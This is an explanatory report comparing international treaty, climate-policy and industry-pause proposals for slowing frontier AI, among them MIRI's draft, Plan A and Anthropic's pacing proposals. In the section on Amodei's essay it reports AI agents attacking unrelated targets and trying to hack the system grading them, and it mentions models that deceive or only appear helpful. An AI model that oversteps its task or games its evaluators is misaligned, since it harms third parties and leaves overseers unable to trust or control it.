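An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other members. A technical body under the Council would track chips, approve training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

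The Council decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees, and it binds the other parties, which can only make suggestions. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, developing countries as a group can block a tighter limit. Scher and colleagues defend the Council's power on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and is quicker than consulting everyone.

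Taiwan is awkward for a treaty between states because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest giving it the same position it has under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

### What developers could still do

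The draft bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and also forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement. The second limit matters because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them are free to download. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can forbid developers from greatly improving them.

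For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would submit its code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

To prevent secret training, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working out what someone could do with an undeclared group of that size. At half its rated speed in a low-precision number format, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.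 They would need the following times:

| Training run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where approval begins | about 7 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins | about 2 years |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4 | about 42 years |

A cheat could therefore evade the approval rule with a small hidden cluster, but would struggle to reach the banned range.

Each country would have 120 days to find these groups of chips, move them into declared buildings where necessary and send the technical body a list. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller group might have to move it to a shared building and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

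The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a plant that it could not monitor would have to stop making them. By default, parties would refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties. The Council could cap the world's yearly output, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead. This power is the closest thing in any of the drafts to the Montreal Protocol's production limits, yet Scher and colleagues cite nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and export controls as its precedents. They mention the Montreal Protocol only as an example of the United States changing its domestic law to carry out a treaty.

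### Restricting research

The draft also restricts research, because rising algorithmic efficiency would weaken a cap on compute alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

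The Montreal Protocol has no equivalent to a ban on AI research, since its parties wanted chemists to look for alternatives. The closest precedent is a 1946 American law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Scher and colleagues call research bans normally a bad idea and say they would rather avoid one. They hope enforcement would be manageable because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, whom officials could interview. They also point to a centre, founded in 1994, that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a completely different approach to AI, which Scher and colleagues admit would be much harder to notice.

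### From a written question to an air strike

Enforcement begins when a party that suspects another of cheating asks it for an explanation. The other party must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can order an inspection at short notice. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

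Any party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may act to stop it, whether or not the builder's country has joined the treaty. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, stop once the threat has gone, and take no territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the air strikes of June 2025, both aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, as evidence that states already behave this way. They prefer to put the threat in writing because they think a clear threat deters better.

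Withdrawing from the treaty would not help a country that wanted to race ahead in AI development. It would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards. Canada, by comparison, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol without penalty.

Because the Council acts by consensus under the draft, neither the United States nor China could be inspected at short notice, or found in violation, without its own consent. The real sanction between them is the right of each to act against the other on its own judgement. Both nuclear powers would thus have to accept a strike on their own data centres as lawful, which is far more than any party to the Montreal Protocol has had to accept.

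### Six stages, and the objections MIRI expects

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch six stages:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs.
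3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement enters into force.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power.
6. The world builds superintelligence with those solutions in place.

The early stages of the proposed treaty resemble the route from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to share information first and set limits later. MIRI responds to the objection that no government wants such a treaty by noting that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss.

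Scher and colleagues also address the objection that the agreement would give governments dangerous surveillance powers. They accept the risk but consider the alternative worse, because the present race could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They would also keep the new powers narrow and share control of them between countries.

Another objection is that the plan is too lenient, because a country that kept its chips could break the agreement and move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might give everyone else a decade or more to respond. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips so that people could continue using today's AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of force to make up for the shorter response time. They admit this compromise may not strike the best balance.

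### Plan A: slow growth, a pause and a restart

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a deal between the same two countries but would use it differently. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the group's recommendation to governments, called Plan A, as a story in which the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

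In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario but speaks only for himself, describes how the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips in the late 2020s and trace the existing ones. The two countries move the chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. The project estimates that this would cover 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

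Companies then keep training new models for profit, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Other countries have little say over the rules, but join in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. A treaty limit that rises on a schedule is unusual, and the Montreal Protocol's limits only came down.

In the scenario, development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Guards and other AI systems watch the models inside sealed data centres, and the models spend the following years working out how to make superintelligence safe. Once people are sure they have AI they can trust, perhaps around 2040, they give it final control over a few things such as nuclear weapons, and development restarts. Explosive progress follows. Alexander says it comes so soon for the sake of the story, and that he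 would give the trusted systems until 2100 if they asked for it.

Under the plan, economic growth would meanwhile reach double and then triple digits, and each American would receive a yearly payment rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These figures depend on the project's forecasts about AI, but they are meant to appeal to people who want economic growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, which reported that people who favour faster AI development had already dismissed the fear behind the plan.

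### What each proposal borrows

| Proposal | Ozone | Nuclear arms control | Chemical weapons | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The Montreal Protocol, as proof that countries can give up a harmful technology | Mutual checks like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency | None cited | CERN and ITER for the shared laboratory; the Manhattan Project for secrecy |
| Miotti's treaty | None cited | Principles of the NPT, including talks to end an arms race | Principles of the Convention | An earlier draft treaty on AI safety |
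| MIRI's draft | One mention, on changing domestic law | The NPT for its main promise; American-Soviet missile treaties for lists, inspections and watching factories | Short-notice inspections, settling disputes and the right to withdraw | American controls on exports and secret research |
| Plan A, in Alexander's account | None cited | Missile treaties and the Iran deal, as warnings that agreements end | None cited | None cited |

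The ozone treaty appears less often in the drafts than in the general case for a cap, where it supports the claim that states can shut down an industry's product by controlling a few suppliers. The drafters turn to treaties between armed opponents when they consider how to deal with a rival who cheats.

### How long to stop, and whether to hide the research

MIRI would keep its limits in place for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a halt of that length would probably collapse. He points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. The Montreal Protocol has lasted much longer, but it became easier to keep as substitutes improved. An AI cap would become harder to keep every year as chips and algorithms improved.

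Scher and colleagues had already argued against Plan A's central assumption that AI systems can do the safety research. They say that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, that better ones are more dangerous to create, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a system is helping or only appearing to. They agree that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a longer one, since leaders could end it early.

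The two plans also treat research in opposite ways. Under Plan A, the sides agree to "let each other see all the AI research", a rule that the forum post *total research transparency would be nice* describes as central to the plan. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody would then probably find and publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas. One of the plan's authors replied that Plan A already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but was open to stricter rules if political support for them appeared.

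The critic wanted American and Chinese officials to sit in each other's laboratories. Another participant asked what secrecy would then achieve, since both governments would learn of the dangerous method and each could use it in secret. The critic still thought the delay was worth having, but put the chance of extinction within three years of such a discovery at 95 per cent.

A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, praised its detail but preferred rationing chips. Governments would build far fewer data centres than in Plan A but let research on algorithms continue. The staff member thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This proposal is closer to a Montreal-style production limit than Plan A, under which the supply of computing power grows enormously. Others favoured "Plan S", a much longer halt that the scenario includes as an alternative, and one author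 conceded that it "might even be better than Plan A".

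## The case for pledges, permits and clubs, modelled on climate policy

A treaty cap requires the United States and China to accept binding limits on their own developers, and neither government has offered to. Some researchers therefore start from what governments might sign today. They look to climate policy, where governments began with a scientific panel and a broad convention, then added national pledges and markets in emission permits. Economists have also proposed clubs of countries that charge outsiders a tariff. All of these tools can start weak and become stricter.

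*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that some researchers doubt a treaty is possible soon because the United States, China and the EU regulate AI differently and compete with one another, and because ratification is slow. They would rather build on bodies that already deal with AI, such as the UN and the G7, and use declarations and voluntary codes to prepare for firmer agreements.

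*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a trade-off in all international agreements between having many members and making strict demands of them. Having more members also slows negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while in the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut.

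People who prefer the climate tools may still accept a cap, and several want an international body that could eventually forbid a training run. They disagree with MIRI mainly about the order, since they would create the institutions first and set the limits later, as governments did for ozone.

### Starting with a framework convention

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes what a framework convention on AI might contain. Governments would agree on its aims and on broad commitments, such as reducing the risks of advanced AI and sharing its benefits. These commitments would bind members from the start, even though they are vague. Governments would also create a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of member governments, to negotiate detailed protocols. Usually only members of the convention can join its protocols, so a government that wants a say in the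 later rules has a reason to sign early.

Villalobos and Maas fear that without a shared convention, the world may split into two systems. The United States and its allies might adopt safety rules light enough to protect their lead, while China might lead a rival group that promised to share the benefits of AI. A convention vague enough for both camps to accept would keep them in the same negotiations. It would also postpone detailed rules until governments understood the technology better. Treaties are hard to amend, so a rushed one could lock in bad rules for decades.

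The drawback is delay. Villalobos and Maas compare the dates on which several framework conventions and their later agreements entered into force:

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | 10 years |
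| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources | 21 years |

Ozone is the exception, where negotiators had alarming new evidence and few producers to deal with. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück's less encouraging explanation for the long gaps, which is that governments choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and they are still deadlocked when they turn to the protocols.

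Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. Governments would write detailed rules now where they agree and settle the rest later. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this, setting full rules on shipments but leaving liability for later. An AI convention could ban highly advanced systems that plan far ahead or might escape control, and allow checks from the start. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Villalobos and Maas believed in 2024 that governments were converging on such bans. That view looks optimistic now that the American president opposes any global regulation of superintelligence.

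The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has already produced a framework convention on AI. It began work in spring 2022 and negotiated for about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Villalobos and Maas note that it does less about the risks of advanced models. It exempts national security, defence and work done before a system's release, and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies. The United States signed it, but the Senate had not approved it by early 2025, according to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*. Governments can evidently agree on an AI treaty in about two years if it hardly restricts the companies building the most advanced models.

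### Four levels of risk

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, sketch a convention with nine possible protocols, on subjects such as benefit-sharing, military AI and manipulation. They would negotiate the one on public safety first, at least among a core group of countries. It would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world:

- Negligible risk: no common rules.
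- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities issue under global standards.
- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may build it until safety methods improve.

The two upper levels would apply MAGIC's monopoly and MIRI's ban, but only to systems that turned out to need them. If progress were slow and researchers learned to control their models, governments would rarely use either level. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could control it, even the joint laboratory would hold back.

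Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at other dangerous industries to decide how much risk is acceptable. Nuclear regulators, for example, typically want the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each kind of AI system, and where the experts disagreed, governments would follow the most cautious estimates. That could make the scheme far stricter than it looks, because if estimates for a new model ranged from one in a million to one in ten, the most cautious expert would in effect decide whether anyone could build it.

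### A treaty that pauses training when tests find danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" with no fixed limit on training. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and supervise any developer whose model exceeded it. The institutes would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management procedures.

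If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make it pause. The same rules would cover any international laboratory, which MAGIC would exempt from the ban, and ideally military projects too. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective.

A conditional treaty should be easier to sign than a cap, because a government that expects its companies' models to pass the tests doesn't expect to lose much. But Britain's institute says the tests cannot yet certify a model as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti has pointed out that they are also poor at proving danger. A model may answer questions about biology and still be of little use to an amateur trying to build a bioweapon, though a model that can't answer them probably can't help anyone build one.

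Under the proposal, the institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but governments must order a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. With present methods, many models would fall into the gap between these two conditions.

The two main rivals, the United States and China, would also have to trust each other's tests. Security rules may prevent an institute from fully testing foreign models, so each country would have to accept the others' results. American officials, for example, would have to rely on Chinese tests of Chinese models. In early 2025 China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

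### Scientific panels

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists assess published studies for the panel, which does no research of its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. The panel's first report appeared in 1990, two years before the climate convention. According to Harvard International Review, most experts who compare climate and AI regulation want a similar body for AI instead of a treaty.

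AI now has two assessments of this kind. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The other comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel has 40 scientists from 37 countries and includes a finding only if it has broad scientific support. Its role is scientific, not regulatory, and a fuller report should follow in 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

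Both assessments follow the IPCC in asking independent experts what the evidence shows. But governments do not approve either one line by line, as they do with the IPCC, and there is no treaty conference to act on the results. Climate scientists can also measure the air themselves, while AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. The UN panel warned that many countries cannot independently evaluate the most advanced systems.

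Both assessments face the evidence dilemma, the risk that proof comes too late. The UN panel acknowledged this risk, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's consensus rule protects its credibility but keeps a new danger out of the report until most experts have accepted it.

Perlo notes that at the first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments judged their earlier efforts inadequate and began the talks that led to Kyoto. This was years before the strong consensus of 2001. He wants governments to draft an AI agreement now, so that a text is ready if the risks become concrete.

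### Buying and selling the right to train

Governments could also limit the total amount of AI training and let developers trade their shares of that total. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes such a market, modelled on the EU's emissions trading system. The World Economic Forum published the article in February 2026, though the views are his own.

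Since 2005 the EU has capped the total emissions of power stations and large factories and issued permits up to that amount. A company that can cut emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. At first regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap. Christoph says the emissions covered have fallen by about 47 per cent. The permit market caused only part of that fall, because renewable power also became cheaper and governments subsidised it.

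Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them in a given period, and issue permits measured in units of compute. Independent evaluators would help set a risk multiplier for each developer. For example, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 8 permits for a 10-unit run, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 15. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating. Money from permit auctions could help poorer countries build the capacity to audit AI.

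An invented example shows what trading adds. Developers A and B each plan to use 10 units of compute, but the cap allows them only 10 in total. Giving up a unit costs A $50 million and B $20 million.

| | A gives up | B gives up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 5 units, costing $250 million | 5 units, costing $100 million | $350 million |
| With trading | nothing | 10 units, costing $200 million | $200 million |

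If A and B start with 5 permits each, both gain if A buys B's permits for between $20 million and $50 million each. At $30 million each, A pays $150 million and avoids a loss of $250 million. B's loss rises from $100 million to $200 million, but the $150 million from A more than covers the increase. Total compute still equals the cap.

Halving the total would be enough for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it. With compute, it also matters how much goes into a single model. If each developer had planned to train one model, A now trains the same model it would have trained without a cap, twice as large as equal cuts would have allowed. The market has halved total compute without lowering the frontier.

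Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and would combine permits with evaluations and other rules. The regulator could forbid anyone to use more than, say, 5 permits on one run, but that limit would be a compute cap, and the market would only divide up what was left. It could instead require two permits per unit for runs above 5 units. A would then need 20 permits for its model, and only 10 exist. The regulator couldn't base this multiplier on tests of the model, because it would have to set the multiplier before the model existed. Permits therefore suit dangers that grow with the total amount of AI development better than the danger of one exceptionally capable model.

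The scheme also needs an authority that can impose a cap and collect fines. The EU had its own legislature and courts when it tightened its carbon market. Christoph doesn't say who would have that authority over the United States and China.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Neither pledges nor permits give a country much reason to join if it can enjoy the benefits from outside. To address this, the American economist William Nordhaus proposed a club in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each member would keep its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax or a permit market. To penalise countries that stayed out, members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon their production had emitted.

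Suppose the carbon price would cost a country $4 billion a year and the tariff is 3 per cent. If the country sells $50 billion of goods a year to club members and its exporters bear the whole tariff, staying out costs $1.5 billion, so it stays out. Once the club has grown enough that its members buy $200 billion of the country's goods a year, staying out costs $6 billion and joining is cheaper. Each new member therefore increases the pressure on countries still outside.

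Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club held together if it cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for very wide participation. At $100, cooperation was much harder to sustain, even with the highest tariff. He assumed that governments would change trade law to permit these tariffs and forbid retaliation.

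The closest AI equivalent is a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. An international organisation would certify countries that met common AI standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The EU already bars from its market AI systems that break its rules. Villalobos and Maas would add rewards for compliant countries, such as access to the benefits of AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime offers help with civilian nuclear technology.

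Such a club could offer its members a market for their AI products, access to leading models, and computing power. Most countries lack these. The National reports that the UN panel found the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. But those two countries, which the club would most need to restrain, have the least need for what it offers. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so the club would have less left to threaten China with. To put effective pressure on either country, the club might have to penalise ordinary goods, as Nordhaus proposed. A limit on frontier AI may also be a greater burden on them than even a high carbon price.

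### The climate record

Critics of this position point out that these tools haven't worked well for climate change itself. Perlo calls the Paris Agreement "a meager pact" that took 21 conferences to reach. Cihon and colleagues add that negotiators weakened it so that an American president could join without the Senate's consent. The United States has since left it twice. According to Harvard International Review, governments avoid criticising one another's weak or broken pledges for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. Resources, an environmental policy magazine, notes that the US federal government has never adopted a carbon price, the climate policy economists favour most.

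Governments also have less time to act on AI than on climate change. Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids", because some experts expect catastrophic risks within years instead of decades. A five-year pledge cycle like the Paris Agreement's would be far too slow for a limit on compute. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer that kept to its original pledge could, after five years, build a system as capable as one that needed 243 times as much compute when the pledge was made.

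Even weak AI commitments have been hard to obtain. Perlo writes that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration he considered weak.

Defenders usually reply that the early pledges built institutions, including the system of reporting and expert review that Paris relies on. Villalobos and Maas argue that a conference of the parties can gradually fill the gaps in a vague treaty, and that ambitious governments can still go further on their own. Cihon and colleagues cite a looser example, a US-led partnership of Asian and Pacific countries. Some credit the partnership with winning voluntary commitments from countries that Kyoto didn't bind.

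For AI, the equivalent would be an agreed way of counting training compute, a register of large data centres, and officials with experience of checking one another's tests. A treaty cap would need all of these too, so the work would be useful even to people who think pledges are too weak. But it would not lower anyone's limit. The EU's carbon market began to cut emissions deeply only after regulators reduced the number of permits, and governments would likewise have to decide to lower the limits on AI.

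## The case for a joint slowdown by the developers themselves

Only a few companies train frontier models, and they could agree to slow down long before governments ratified a treaty. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wants them to start now. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his argument that companies should set standards together while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

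Most supporters of this route see company promises as a temporary substitute for law. They hope that legislators will copy whatever works, and that countries with similar laws will then find it easier to write a treaty. The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A begins with a deal between the United States and China, now says in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

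### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how a joint slowdown could work. Suppose a test shows that company A's new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Company A stops training that model and any similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Companies B and C hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models. Meanwhile, company A isolates the dangerous model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Training resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one it failed.

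This scheme takes effect only after a model fails a test, whereas a compute cap applies to every large training run. The scheme resembles the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, but companies could start it without their governments.

Alaga and Schuett argue that the scheme would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since one company's failure would stop them all. Researchers would also have a dangerous model to study, whereas earlier safety work often relied on theory or toy examples. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that a developer should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

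They leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another model must be for its developer to stop too. Companies could also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then apply all the improvements at once when it ended, producing a sudden jump in ability.

The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
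|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

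Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor the most promising compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, but think the law should eventually require pauses. They like purely voluntary pausing least, because a single company that ignored it might cause severe harm.

### Anthropic's June proposal and the July letter

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, though it did not stop any of its own work. Quartz reports that the company's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that companies would need a way to confirm that their rivals had stopped, an agreed definition of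 what counts as too fast, and somebody with the authority to call a halt. None of these existed. Anthropic said it would convene talks with governments, researchers and other developers.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. The employees did not ask for a pause, and argued that no company or country could slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

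The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The letter therefore had support from company leaders as well as staff, but it did not commit either group to any action.

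### Amodei's September essay

Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

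His other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have far more to study. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

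Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices, including how it trains models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
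3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei describes, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

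Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supports the essay, but that Washington and Beijing both rejected it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, sets up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints a committee of independent directors to make sure managers fix any problems.

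The accord supports part of Amodei's first step, but its four layers do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

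The companies' agreement could still be useful to people who want a slowdown. The companies agreed to meet and set common safety standards, and the text accepts that it may make sense to turn the controls into law later. But they have no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after meeting quite different standards.

### Evaluators, a delayed model and a two-week wait

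In October Anthropic let in six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

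Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval first.

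Shortly before these terms were announced, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the arrangements but says neither company has delivered the full access it promised.

On 30 November Amodei gave details of a delay that Anthropic had disclosed to investors in October. The company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. The delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's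 systems. Anthropic had also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic will also test a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a new model before it is used to help build the next one.

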